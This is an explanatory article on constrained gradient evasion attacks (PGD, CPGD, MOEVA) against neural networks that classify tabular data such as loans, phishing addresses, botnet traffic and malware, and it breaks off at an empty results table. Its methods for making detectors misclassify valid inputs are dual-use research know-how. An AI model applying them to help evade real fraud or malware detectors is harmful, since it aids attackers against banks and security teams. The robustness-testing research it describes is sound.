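# Constrained projected gradient descent attacks on tabular neural networks

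## Gradient attacks and the rules that rows of data must obey

Constrained projected gradient descent attacks test neural networks that classify tabular data. Each row of the data describes one thing, such as a loan application, a web address or a hospital patient, and each column, or feature, records one fact about it. The attacks use the network's gradients to change a row so that the network misclassifies it, while the row still obeys the rules of its domain. For example, a loan instalment must be consistent with the loan amount.

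Banks, hospitals and security teams use classifiers of this kind, and some of the people being classified would benefit from a different result. Researchers therefore attack the models to learn how easily someone else could. The main difficulty of the field is telling whether an attack failed because the model is robust, meaning that small changes to a row do not flip its decisions, or because the attack was too weak to find the changes that would.

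### Evasion attacks and projected gradient descent

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a sample that stays similar to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. NIST also classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between.

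Gradient attacks assume white-box access, because computing a network's exact gradients requires its weights. This assumption is strong, since few fraudsters have a copy of the bank's network. NIST makes it anyway to test a system against the worst-case adversary.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard gradient attack. It starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. PGD raises it by adjusting the input:

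1. Start at the original row x, or at a random point near it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each feature, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply.
3. Move each feature by a set step length α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the row is now further from the original than the perturbation budget ε allows, project it: replace it with the nearest point that lies within the budget.
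5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where y is the correct class, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss, sign keeps only the plus or minus of each of its entries, and Π is the projection. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single such step of length ε and stops.

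The points within the budget form a ball around the original row, and the shape of the ball depends on how one measures distance. For a change δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) to the n features of a row, the two common choices are

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single feature, so its ball is a box. Projection is easy in both cases. For L-infinity, PGD clips each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε. For L2, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε.

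A toy phishing detector illustrates the steps. It has two features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes the probability of phishing as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) with z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1. It raises an alarm at 0.5 or above. The phishing row (0.50, 0.20) gets a probability of 0.65, which is a loss of 0.44. The gradient of the loss is (−1.42, 0.71), so lowering x₁ and raising x₂ both increase the loss. With α = 0.1, the first step leads to (0.40, 0.30), where the probability is exactly 0.50 and the detector still raises an alarm. The row has moved an L2 distance of 0.14, which is within the budget of ε = 0.15, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The second step leads to (0.30, 0.40), which is 0.28 from the start, so the projection moves the row back to (0.394, 0.306). The probability there is 0.49, so the detector misses the phishing page.

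Mądry and colleagues also gave the main argument for trusting PGD as a test. They chose five images from two standard collections, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for each image were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD withstands gradient attacks in general. Their evidence comes from images, where every point in the ball is a legitimate input. In tabular data, the points with the highest loss may be rows that cannot exist, which are useless to an attacker.

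### Why an altered row can be impossible

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and each number may take any value in a fixed range, often 0 to 255, regardless of its neighbours. If every pixel shifts slightly, the result is still an image, usually of the same thing. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) notes that an attack on images only has to clip pixels that leave the range. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, point out that the budget ε for images both preserves the picture's meaning, because people would still put it in the same class, and keeps the picture from turning into noise.

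For tables the budget guarantees neither. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. Suppose a gradient step lowers the loan amount to $9,000 and raises the instalment a little, because each change raises the loss. Both new values are plausible on their own, and the row is still close to the original. But a $9,000 loan on those terms has an instalment of $298.93, so the altered row describes a loan that no lender could have issued. PGD can produce such a row because nothing in its update rule ties the instalment to the amount.

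Attacks can break the rules far more crudely than this. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a tree-based network intrusion detector using 1,000 traffic records. One of their attacks was HopSkipJump, which comes from image research and needs only the model's predictions, not its gradients. The records store the state of a connection in one-hot form, with a 1 in the column for that state and a 0 in the columns for all other states. HopSkipJump wrote values as high as 247,739 into these columns. It changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but only 0.12% after Silva and colleagues discounted the unrealistic rows. A version that restored legal categories at the end changed 42.9% both before and after the discount.

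The same experiment shows that bad attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. Silva and colleagues rate robustness from 0 to 100 and, in their worst-case rating, count only the most effective attack for each goal. The detector scored 73 ("robust") against the image attacks in their original form, but 13 ("not robust") against attacks that respected the categories. Even the lower score may be too high, since their check covers the coding of categories and ignores rules that link one feature to another.

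### Four kinds of constraint

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) defines a general language for such rules, which later attacks and benchmarks adopted. The rules for one domain make up its constraint set, written Ω, and a row is valid if it satisfies all of them. The rules fall into four types.

Immutability constraints fix the features that an attacker cannot change. In a data set of Lending Club loans, the company controls 19 features, so a borrower who wants a better score cannot change them.

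Boundaries set the lowest and highest values a feature can take. For the Lending Club data, the researchers used the extremes in the training set. This choice is cautious because it forbids the attacker from using a loan slightly larger than any in that set, even though such a loan could exist.

A feature's type specifies whether its value is continuous, a whole number or a category. For example, a web address cannot contain 2.4 slashes, and a one-hot group must contain exactly one 1.

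Relation constraints link several features, and they cause most of the trouble. Some are simple inequalities: the hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the address. Some are conditional: if "http" occurs in an address, at least one slash must occur too. The instalment rule is an equation, and a non-linear one. With loan amount L, monthly interest rate R and term T in months, the instalment is

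I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A small language built on numeric expressions can express all these constraints. An expression is a constant, a feature, a feature's value in the original row, or two expressions joined by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A constraint either compares two expressions (<, ≤, =, ≠, ≥, >) or requires a feature to take one of a listed set of values. "And" and "or" combine constraints.

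The language has no "if", but "or" can replace it, so the rule about slashes becomes "the count of 'http' is at most 0, or the count of slashes is above 0". The language also has no operator for powers, but for any given whole-number term, (1 + R)ᵀ can be written as a repeated multiplication, and "or" can join one formula per term. Formulas can refer to original values, so they can express immutability as "this feature equals its original value". They can also express one-sided rules. In a data set of network traffic, for example, the attacker can add connections but cannot remove those already made, so the number of connections must be at least the original number. Simonetto and colleagues translate each formula into a penalty function, which their gradient attack, CPGD, subtracts from the loss.

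### What counts as a successful attack

With Ω in place the goal of the attacker has three parts. Let H(x) be the class that the model gives to row x, and y the correct class. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

- H(x + δ) ≠ y: the model misclassifies the new row;
- ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε: the change stays within the budget under the chosen norm;
- x + δ satisfies Ω: the new row is valid.

The threat model behind this goal assumes that the attacker knows the network and its parameters, the list of features and the whole of Ω, and can set the mutable features directly. However, the system accepts only valid rows. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a deployment in which a monitoring system checks each input, quarantines any row that breaks a constraint, and returns a rejection. An attack that uses an invalid row therefore fails even if the network would have misclassified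 that row.

PGD handles the first two conditions but not the third. A second projection, onto the set of valid rows, would enforce the third, but that set has no convenient shape. Integer and categorical columns break it into separate slices, either-or rules split it further, and an equation like the instalment rule confines it to a curved surface. Finding the nearest valid row is therefore an optimisation problem in its own right. Even once that row is found, the model may well classify it correctly.

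The success rate, a common measure of attack strength, is the share of original rows for which the attack finds a valid, misclassified row within the budget. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) also report the share of rows for which the attack satisfied the constraints and the share for which it fooled the model regardless of the constraints. Both matter because an attack can fool the model while breaking the constraints. Against a neural network that detects botnets (groups of hijacked computers), plain PGD fooled the model on 100% of the rows but satisfied the constraints on 0%, so its success rate was 0%. On the Lending Club loans, it fooled the model on 22.2% of the rows and satisfied the constraints on 0%, again for a success rate of 0%.

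An attack can find valid rows and misclassified rows and still fail, because a single row has to be both. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, MOEVA, an evolutionary search that uses no gradients, found a valid row and a misclassified row for every malware sample, but it found a row that was both for only 39.3% of them.

Robust accuracy is the share of rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Researchers compare it with clean accuracy, which is accuracy on the same rows before the attack. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* and *Tabular Bench*, the attack skips rows that the model already misclassifies, and these count as errors. If the attack returns an invalid row, the benchmark restores the original row and counts it as correctly classified.

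This last convention is important for interpreting results. Suppose a detector recognises 930 of 1,000 phishing addresses, a clean accuracy of 93%. An attack alters those 930 rows and fools the detector with 600 of them, but 570 of the 600 break a constraint. Only the other 30 count as successful attacks, so robust accuracy is 90% and the detector looks almost unaffected. Robust accuracy would be 90% whether no valid row near those 570 could fool the detector or many could and the attack missed them.

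The botnet detector is a real example of the second kind. It would look perfectly robust if tested only with PGD, which had a success rate of 0%, but MOEVA succeeded on 100% of the rows against the same network and under the same constraints. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on a model's robustness, and a stronger attack can lower it.

### The five data sets

Most experiments on constrained gradient attacks use the same few data sets. For their benchmark, TabularBench, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy searched extensively for public, two-class data sets from real applications with known relations between features. They found only five, so general conclusions about tabular models are based on a small number of data sets.

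| Data set | Task | Class the attacker wants to escape | Rows | Features | Relation constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Credit scoring | Rejected loan | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 |
| URL | Phishing detection | Phishing address | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| CTU-13 | Botnet detection | Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| WiDS | Survival in intensive care | Patient who does not survive | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |
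| Malware | Malware detection | Malicious program | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |

The papers differ slightly on the counts: some give LCLD 9 relation constraints and WiDS 31.

Researchers attack only rows from the critical class, which is listed in the third column. For example, a phisher wants a phishing page to be classified as harmless, but nobody gains from having a harmless page classified as phishing.

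LCLD is the Lending Club data. All of its loans were granted, and the label records whether the borrower repaid the loan or the company wrote it off. The papers treat the written-off loans, about 20% of the total, as those a lender should reject. One-hot encoding turns the 28 features into 47 columns. Seven of the 10 relation constraints are non-linear, including the instalment rule.

URL is the simplest of the five. Its features are counts of characters and substrings in a web address, plus outside information such as page rank. Half of its 14 relations are linear, like the hostname rule, and half are conditional.

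The CTU-13 dataset summarises the packets, bytes and durations of traffic on a university network by port. Only 0.7% of the rows are botnet traffic, and the attacker can change 432 of the 756 features. The dataset's 360 constraints include physical limits of the network, such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes.

WiDS contains medical measurements of patients in intensive care. It is hard to think of anyone who would profit from making a dying patient look likely to survive, so attacks on WiDS are better read as tests of the model's stability than as examples of realistic crimes.

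The Malware dataset represents Windows program files by features such as the code libraries and functions they import. It has few constraints, but they span many columns. One requires that the number of individually listed function imports not exceed the file's total import count, which links a very large number of columns.

### Where the attacks come from

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on tabular models, found by searching four academic databases in early 2025 and following up citations. The studies contain 61 distinct attacks, 19 of which rely on gradients. Of those 19, 13 adapt attacks first built for images, including PGD and its forerunner, the iterative fast gradient method. The adaptations typically keep the gradient step and add either a projection that restores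 validity or a loss penalty for breaking constraints.

Dyrmishi and colleagues take this to mean that small changes to existing attacks may often be enough, though they add that categories and complicated relations can still require specialised methods. Judging by their counts, much of the harder work remains. Of the 53 studies, 38 deal with rules on types and ranges, 33 with immutable features, and 28 with relations between features, the kind of rule that plain PGD breaks most easily. Only 13 deal with all three.

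## CPGD: subtracting constraint penalties from the loss

Plain PGD breaks relation constraints because its update does not take them into account. In the paper that introduced the constraint language, Simonetto and colleagues first used a solver to correct PGD's output, but this never produced a successful attack. They then built the constraints into the objective that PGD maximises. This method, constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), succeeded on about a tenth of the loans in their test and on none of the botnet traffic.

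### Correcting PGD's output with a solver

The experiments tested both ideas on two neural networks, one trained on the Lending Club loans (LCLD) and one on the botnet data (CTU-13). The loan network is small, with three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, and its predictions are mediocre. Given one loan that went bad and one that did not, it ranks the bad one as riskier about 72% of the time. The botnet network ranks a botnet row above a normal one 99% of the time. The attacks started from 4,000 randomly chosen loans in the critical class and from all 389 botnet rows in the test set that the network detected. With every feature scaled between 0 and 1, the L2 budget was 0.2 for loans and 4.0 for botnet traffic.

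The solver was Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. After PGD altered a row, the researchers used Gurobi to look for a row close to PGD's that obeyed every constraint and stayed within the budget. On the botnet data, Gurobi found valid rows for all 389 originals, and the network correctly classified them all as botnet traffic. On the loan data, it found valid rows for only 2.43% of the original rows, and the network classified all of those valid rows correctly too.

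The botnet result is easier to understand given that the solver uses only the constraints and a distance to minimise, with no information about the network. In the earlier loan example, PGD lowers the amount from $10,000 to $9,000 and raises the instalment above $332.14. If that mismatch is what fools the network, the solver must remove it to produce a valid row, either by cutting the instalment to $298.93 or by raising the amount again. Since the original row satisfied all the constraints, correcting a violation will often undo part of the attack.

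Simonetto and colleagues report that on most loans the solver could not find an optimal solution within the allowed distance. The original row is always valid and within that distance, but there may be no valid row near PGD's output. Most of the loan relations are also non-linear, which makes the search hard.

### Turning rules into penalties

CPGD takes the constraints into account at every step, so it needs a number that measures how badly a row breaks each one. The researchers get this number by translating the constraint language piece by piece. Here ψ is a numeric expression, ω is a constraint, and τ is a tiny positive number.

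| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ω₁ and ω₂ | penalty of ω₁ + penalty of ω₂ |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties |
| ψ is one of ψ₁, …, ψₖ | the smallest of \|ψ − ψ₁\|, …, \|ψ − ψₖ\| |
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ) |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | \|ψ₁ − ψ₂\| |

Swapping the two sides gives the penalties for > and ≥. The table has no entry for ≠, but it can be written as "less than or greater than".

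The penalty for an inequality is a hinge function, which is zero while the inequality holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation. A 30-character hostname in a 25-character web address has a penalty of 5. For an equation, the penalty is the gap between the two sides, so a $9,000 loan with an instalment of $335 instead of $298.93 has a penalty of 36.07. When constraints are joined by "and", their penalties are added because all of them must hold. For "or", the penalty is the smallest one, since satisfying any one constraint is enough.

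The rule about slashes shows a limit of translating constraints into penalties. A row satisfies the rule if its count of "http" is at most 0 or its count of slashes is above 0. An address with one "http" and no slash has penalties of 1 and τ for the two parts, and its total penalty is the smaller one, τ. The row therefore counts as almost valid, since a slash count of 0.001 would satisfy the formula. Only the separate rule on feature types requires the count to be a whole number.

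### The objective and the update rule

CPGD looks for the change δ that makes the following as large as possible, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε:

l(h(x + δ), y) − Σᵢ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ)

Here h is the network's output, l is the classification loss and the sum runs over the constraints in Ω. A row that fools the network but breaks constraints scores lower than a valid row that fools it equally well. The loss and the penalties all have the same weight, so a constraint on large quantities can affect the score more than a constraint on small ones.

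One of the loan constraints is that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. Suppose the loss rises by 0.3 for each extra open account and falls by 0.2 for each extra account in total. While the constraint holds, its penalty is flat and has no effect, so the attack raises the number of open accounts and lowers the total. Once open accounts exceed the total, the penalty has a slope of +1 for open accounts and −1 for the total. Subtracting these from the loss slopes gives 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, so the next step moves both features back towards validity. If the loss slope were steeper than 1, the penalty would be too weak to reverse the attack.

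CPGD does not use every penalty in this way. The sum of all penalties is generally not convex, which means that it can have several separate valleys, and following the slope downhill may end in a valley where rules are still broken. Simonetto and colleagues therefore take gradients only of the convex penalties. Penalties for linear inequalities and linear equations are convex. The minimum that translates "or" usually is not, and neither is the penalty for the instalment equation. For these constraints CPGD relies on a repair function R, which corrects the row directly. One round of the attack is

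xₜ₊₁ = Π( R( xₜ + α · sgn( ∇l(h(xₜ), y) − Σⱼ ∇penalty(xₜ, φⱼ) ) ) )

where the φⱼ are the constraints with convex penalties, α is the step length and Π is the projection onto the budget.

The formula leaves several practical matters open. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, spell them out:

- With the L2 norm, "sgn" does not keep only the signs. It divides the gradient by its length, so steep and shallow slopes give steps of equal size.
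- The attack sets the gradient to zero for immutable features, so they never move.
- It rounds whole-number features back in the direction of the original value, which keeps them inside their bounds.
- Repair applies only to constraints of the form "this feature equals this expression". For the instalment, it computes the right-hand side from the amount, rate and term and writes in the answer.

They restrict repair to that form because fixing one constraint could otherwise break another, which would then need fixing too. This leaves some constraints that neither mechanism covers, such as an "or" rule between two counts that has a non-convex penalty and no feature to recompute. Maxime Cordy, a co-author, similarly said in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022) that CPGD has only limited success because many constraints found in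 practice are not differentiable.

The order of repair and projection also matters, because the attack fails on any row that breaks an equation or falls outside the budget. The 2022 CPGD formula repairs the row and then projects it, which can break an equation that the repair has just restored. The later papers project first and repair afterwards, which can move the row outside the budget.

### Results on loans and botnet traffic

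In the table, the last column is the success rate, and the two before it count valid and misclassified rows separately.

| Data set | Attack | Constraints satisfied (%) | Network fooled (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 |
| LCLD | PGD, then solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| LCLD | CPGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| LCLD | MOEVA | 100 | 99.9 | 97.48 |
| CTU-13 | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
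| CTU-13 | PGD, then solver | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CTU-13 | CPGD | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| CTU-13 | MOEVA | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the penalties and the repair, CPGD fooled the loan network about as often as PGD did, and its output was valid for 61.68% of the loans, while PGD's was never valid. But only about 45% of the altered loans that fooled the network were valid, compared with 66% of those that did not fool it. CPGD produced a valid loan that fooled the network in about 394 of 4,000 attempts, while MOEVA's evolutionary search found nearly 3,900 against the same network.

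On the botnet data, CPGD fooled the network 17.57% of the time, compared with 100% for PGD, and still produced no valid rows. Simonetto and colleagues blame the 360 constraints, whose penalty gradients can point in opposing directions.

### Later tests with different versions of CPGD

The same research group measured CPGD again in 2023 and 2024, on larger and more modern networks. Both tests used an L2 budget of 0.5 and ten iterations, and they shared three network designs. TabTransformer uses attention, the mechanism behind language models, to represent categorical features. RLN learns during training how strongly to regularize its weights, and VIME first learns from unlabelled rows. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after CPGD.

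| Data set | Network | 2023: clean → attacked | 2024: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 → 21.8 | 93.6 → 91.9 |
| URL | RLN | 94.4 → 21.7 | 94.4 → 92.8 |
| URL | VIME | 92.5 → 54.7 | 92.5 → 90.7 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 70.6 → 58.4 | 69.5 → 69.5 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.1 → 1.9 | 68.3 → 68.3 |
| LCLD | VIME | 66.6 → 13.7 | 67.0 → 67.0 |

These differences are very large for attacks that share a name. The networks are unlikely to be the cause, at least on the phishing data (URL), where their clean accuracies are identical in both papers and MOEVA's results against them match to the last printed digit. The CPGD code must therefore have changed.

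Repair probably accounts for part of the gap on the loan data. The 2023 version of CPGD repairs the row in every round, and when the target was TabTransformer, its altered loans satisfied each of nine relations at least 96% of the time. But in 2024, Simonetto and colleagues write that CPGD does not check constraints between iterations, and they present repair as a new part of its successor, CAPGD. Repair cannot explain the gap on the phishing data, because they find in the same paper that it makes almost no difference there.

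Step length is a better candidate for that gap. Both papers give the schedule as

η(k) = ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋)

where k is the current round, K the total number of rounds, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 1,000 rounds the step stays at ε/10 for the first 142 and then shrinks by a factor of ten every 142 rounds. With ten rounds, ⌊10/7⌋ is 1, so the step shrinks tenfold after every single round. If each step has the scheduled length, the steps add up to ε/10 + ε/100 + …, or at most a ninth of the budget. An attack that hardly moves would explain the 2024 phishing figures. The 2023 figures look too good for such short steps, so the earlier code probably took longer ones.

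A network that seems robust to one implementation of CPGD may be vulnerable to another. On the loan data, CPGD appeared to have no effect on RLN in the 2024 test, but another implementation fooled a nearly identical network on almost every row within the same budget. On the botnet data, neither implementation produced a valid row that fooled any of the three networks.

### Training a network on CPGD's examples

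In their 2022 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training, which adds the attacks' altered rows to the training data with their correct labels, could protect a model. To compare CPGD with MOEVA fairly, they used only training loans on which both attacks had succeeded, so both retrained networks learned from the same number of examples. They then attacked the networks with four times the budget used to generate those examples.

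| Loan network | CPGD success rate (%) | MOEVA success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 9.85 | 97.48 |
| Retrained on CPGD's examples | 8.78 | 94.90 |
| Retrained on MOEVA's examples | 2.70 | 85.20 |

Training on CPGD's examples was a poor defense, even against CPGD itself. It slowed MOEVA early in its search, but the benefit shrank as the search went on. The networks trained on CPGD's and MOEVA's examples were given equal numbers from the same loans, so MOEVA's advantage must lie in the examples themselves. One difference is that MOEVA returns many candidates for each loan, and the researchers kept the one that the network misclassified most confidently. On the botnet data, CPGD produced no successful examples to use for training.

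### Engineered constraints and blocked gradients

The researchers also tried to defend the networks by giving attackers more rules to obey. They took pairs of important features and added a column for each pair:

fₑ(x) = (m₁ ≤ x₁) XOR (m₂ ≤ x₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two features in the training data, and XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of the two statements is true. Suppose the average loan is $15,000 and the average income is $75,000. For a loan of $10,000 to someone who earns $90,000, the new column is 1. If the attacker raises the loan to $16,000, both values are above average and the column must change to 0. A new constraint requires the column to match its definition.

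To limit the number of new columns, the researchers chose the largest group of features whose pairs number at most a quarter of the existing columns. The loan data's 47 columns gain 10 more, from five features, and the botnet data's 756 columns gain 171, from 19 features. They retrained the networks on the wider tables, checked that ordinary performance stayed about the same, and assumed the attacker knew the new columns and rules.

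In 2022 the researchers presented engineered constraints as a defence that is as effective as adversarial training. With these constraints, CPGD's success rate on the loan data fell from 9.85% to 0%. MOEVA's fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan data and from 100% to 0% on the botnet data.

CPGD's zero result is a sign of blocked gradients. XOR jumps between 0 and 1 at the averages and is flat everywhere else, so it has no slope to guide the attack back to a valid row. The new column is also an ordinary input to the network, so the loss gradient can push it away from its correct value. Researchers call this gradient masking, where the gradients stop guiding the attack but the model's weaknesses remain. They do remain here, since MOEVA still found valid, misclassified versions of four loans in five. An attacker could also get around the problem by recomputing the new columns after each step.

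The distance measure may explain MOEVA's drop to 0% on the botnet data, though the drop looks more like real robustness. The new columns contain only 0s and 1s. When one of the 19 chosen features crosses its average, all 18 columns that involve it must flip. If those columns count towards the distance, the flips alone produce an L2 distance of √18, or 4.24, just over the limit of 4.0. On the loans, a single flip would produce a distance of 1, five times the limit. The defence would then work by putting certain changes over the limit, regardless of how the network responds to them.

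In his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, Simonetto (2024) is more cautious than the original paper. He reports the same numbers as constraint engineering instead of defence, and concedes that adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, might break it. Such an attack would be simple in a deployed system, because the bank's own software would fill in the XOR columns correctly from the application. The applicant would only have to choose the loan and the other facts on the form. A fair test would recompute the columns automatically and measure distance on the original features alone.

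## Why penalty terms leave constraints violated

Despite its penalties, CPGD left many altered loans and every altered botnet row invalid. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the number of rounds from 500 to 2,000, the success rate rose only from 8.88% to 10.75% on the loans and stayed at 0% on the botnet traffic. Varying the budget between 0.5 and 8 also made no real difference on the botnet traffic.

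Optimisation theory explains part of this failure, and later experiments on the botnet constraints explain another part. The rest of the explanation is inferred from the shape of the penalties.

### When the loss outweighs the penalty

Take a single feature x and a rule that x must equal c. Suppose the loss rises by a for each unit of x, and the penalty has a weight of μ. The attack then maximises

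a·x − μ·|x − c|

Below c, raising x increases the loss and reduces the penalty, so the attack raises x. Above c, each further unit adds a to the loss and μ to the penalty. If μ is larger than a, the loss minus the penalty is highest at c and the rule holds. If a is larger, this difference keeps rising and the attack continues to the edge of the budget, where it would also have ended with no penalty. A weight that is slightly too small can therefore lead to a large violation.

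The exact-penalty theorem extends this result to many features and rules. It uses Lagrange multipliers. The multiplier of a constraint is the rate at which the highest achievable loss would rise if the constraint became slightly looser, and in the example above it is a. Let x* be a valid row with a higher loss than any valid row near it. Under standard conditions on smoothness, x* is also a local maximum of

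loss − μ · (sum of the penalties)

whenever μ exceeds the largest multiplier in absolute size. With a smaller weight, the attack can usually gain by breaking a rule.

CPGD fixes the penalty weight at one, but some multipliers may be one or greater. Its successor CAPGD adapts the step length but keeps the same objective. TabularBench's documented settings for CAPGD include the budget, the number of rounds and the number of restarts, but no penalty weight. Dividing the combined gradient by its length does not help, because it scales the loss and the penalties equally.

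Cross-entropy loss makes it harder to choose a fixed penalty weight, because the slope of the loss grows as the attack succeeds. In the toy phishing detector, the loss rises at a rate of 4(1 − p) for each unit decrease in x₁, where p is the predicted probability of phishing. Suppose a rule sets a lower limit for x₁ and violations are penalized with a weight of 2. While p is above 0.5, the slope of the loss is below 2, so the penalty can enforce the rule. Once p drops below 0.5, the detector misses the phishing page, but the slope exceeds 2, so the attack can increase its penalized objective by breaking the rule.

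The loan results fit this pattern, since the altered loans that the network misclassified were valid less often than the others. They do not prove it, because larger changes to a row could make both misclassification and violations more likely.

### The same violation in dollars and on a scale from 0 to 1

The multiplier of a constraint depends on its units. If loosening a rule by one dollar raises the loss by 0.002, a penalty weight of one is more than enough. If the same rule is written in thousands of dollars, its multiplier is 2 and a weight of one is too small.

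In the earlier example, cutting the loan from $10,000 to $9,000 without changing the instalment violates the instalment rule by $33.21.

Suppose that instalments in the data span $1,600 and that the network receives them on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the $33.21 violation gives a penalty of 33.21/1,600, or about 0.021. The attack can offset this by lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.50 to about 0.49. If the violation is measured in dollars, the penalty is 33.21. Even lowering the probability from 0.50 to one in a million would not offset that, because it adds only 13.1 to the loss.

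The released code probably measures violations in the original units, because the instalment formula wouldn't work otherwise. If the amount, rate and term were each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, even a genuine loan would fail the equation. An example in the TabularBench documentation also computes a penalty and its gradient directly from the values in the phishing data, without rescaling. CAPGD takes the scaler and the constraints as separate inputs, so it could convert a row back to original units before checking it. The code could still rescale the penalties themselves in a later step.

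Measuring violations in original units creates a different problem, because the penalty for a rule about large quantities can outweigh every other term. With the figures above, moving the instalment across its whole scaled range changes the penalty by up to 1,600. The same move for the number of open accounts, which might range up to 80, changes that rule's penalty by up to 80. The slope of the loss may be only 2 or 3. If the attack has broken both rules, nearly all of its next step goes toward satisfying the instalment equation, and the network's output hardly affects the direction. The 2022 version of CPGD avoids this for the instalment because it leaves non-convex rules to the repair function, but the objective in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) includes every penalty.

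On the botnet data, CPGD fooled the network far less often than plain PGD, so the penalties must have strongly influenced the attack's direction. They were therefore probably not too weak overall.

### Equations and fixed steps

A rule such as "hostname length is at most URL length" allows a whole region of values, so an attack can change a row within that region and still satisfy the rule. In a table with three continuous columns, the rows that satisfy one equation form only a two-dimensional surface, and a step that crosses the surface will almost never end on it.

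Even a sufficiently heavy penalty does not solve this. In the one-feature example, let c be 1/3, and let μ be larger than a, so that the best value is exactly 1/3. An attack that starts at 0 with steps of 0.1 reaches 0.3 and then alternates between 0.4 and 0.3. Shorter steps shrink the violation but do not remove it, so an attack with steps of 0.01 would end up alternating between 0.33 and 0.34.

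In practice, a checker can allow a small tolerance, as TabularBench's equality test does, which turns the sheet into a thin slab. A tolerance of one cent either way gives the instalment a valid band two cents wide. If instalments span $1,600, that band covers 0.0000125 of the scaled range. CPGD's ten-round schedule with a budget of 0.5 starts with a step of 0.05 and shrinks it tenfold each round, so steps are shorter than the band's width from the fifth onward. But those steps together cover less than 0.000006, so they cannot close a larger gap left by the earlier steps.

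Equations over many columns are harder to satisfy. The botnet data has two that involve 90 features each. In each equation, two groups of columns must have equal totals because they count the same packets in different ways. If all 90 columns can change and share one scale, an L2 step directly down the penalty's gradient changes the gap between the totals by √90, or about 9.5, times the step length, so the step can easily overshoot. The loss gradient also changes many of the same columns, and the totals stay equal only if all those changes cancel. If the attack then rounds each packet count separately, it can make equal totals unequal again.

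### Testing the botnet constraints group by group

Simonetto and colleagues attributed the botnet result to conflict between the gradients of the 360 penalties. For example, penalties can conflict if an attack has given a port a minimum of 6 packets, a maximum of 5 and a total of 4. The minimum must not exceed the maximum, so one penalty pushes the maximum up, but the maximum must not exceed the total, so another pushes it down. With equal weights, the two pushes cancel. The minimum and the total can still move towards validity, but only the gradient of the loss now moves the maximum.

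In his thesis, Simonetto tested which constraints cause the failure. He sorted the 360 rules into four groups: the equation for packets sent, the equation for packets received, 34 limits of 1,500 bytes per packet, and 324 inequalities between statistics such as minimum, maximum and sum. He then ran CAPGD while enforcing only some of the rules. He attacked TabTransformer, RLN and VIME, as well as TabNet, which uses attention to choose features in successive steps, and STG, which learns gates that switch features on or off. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

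| Relation constraints enforced | RLN | STG | TabNet | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
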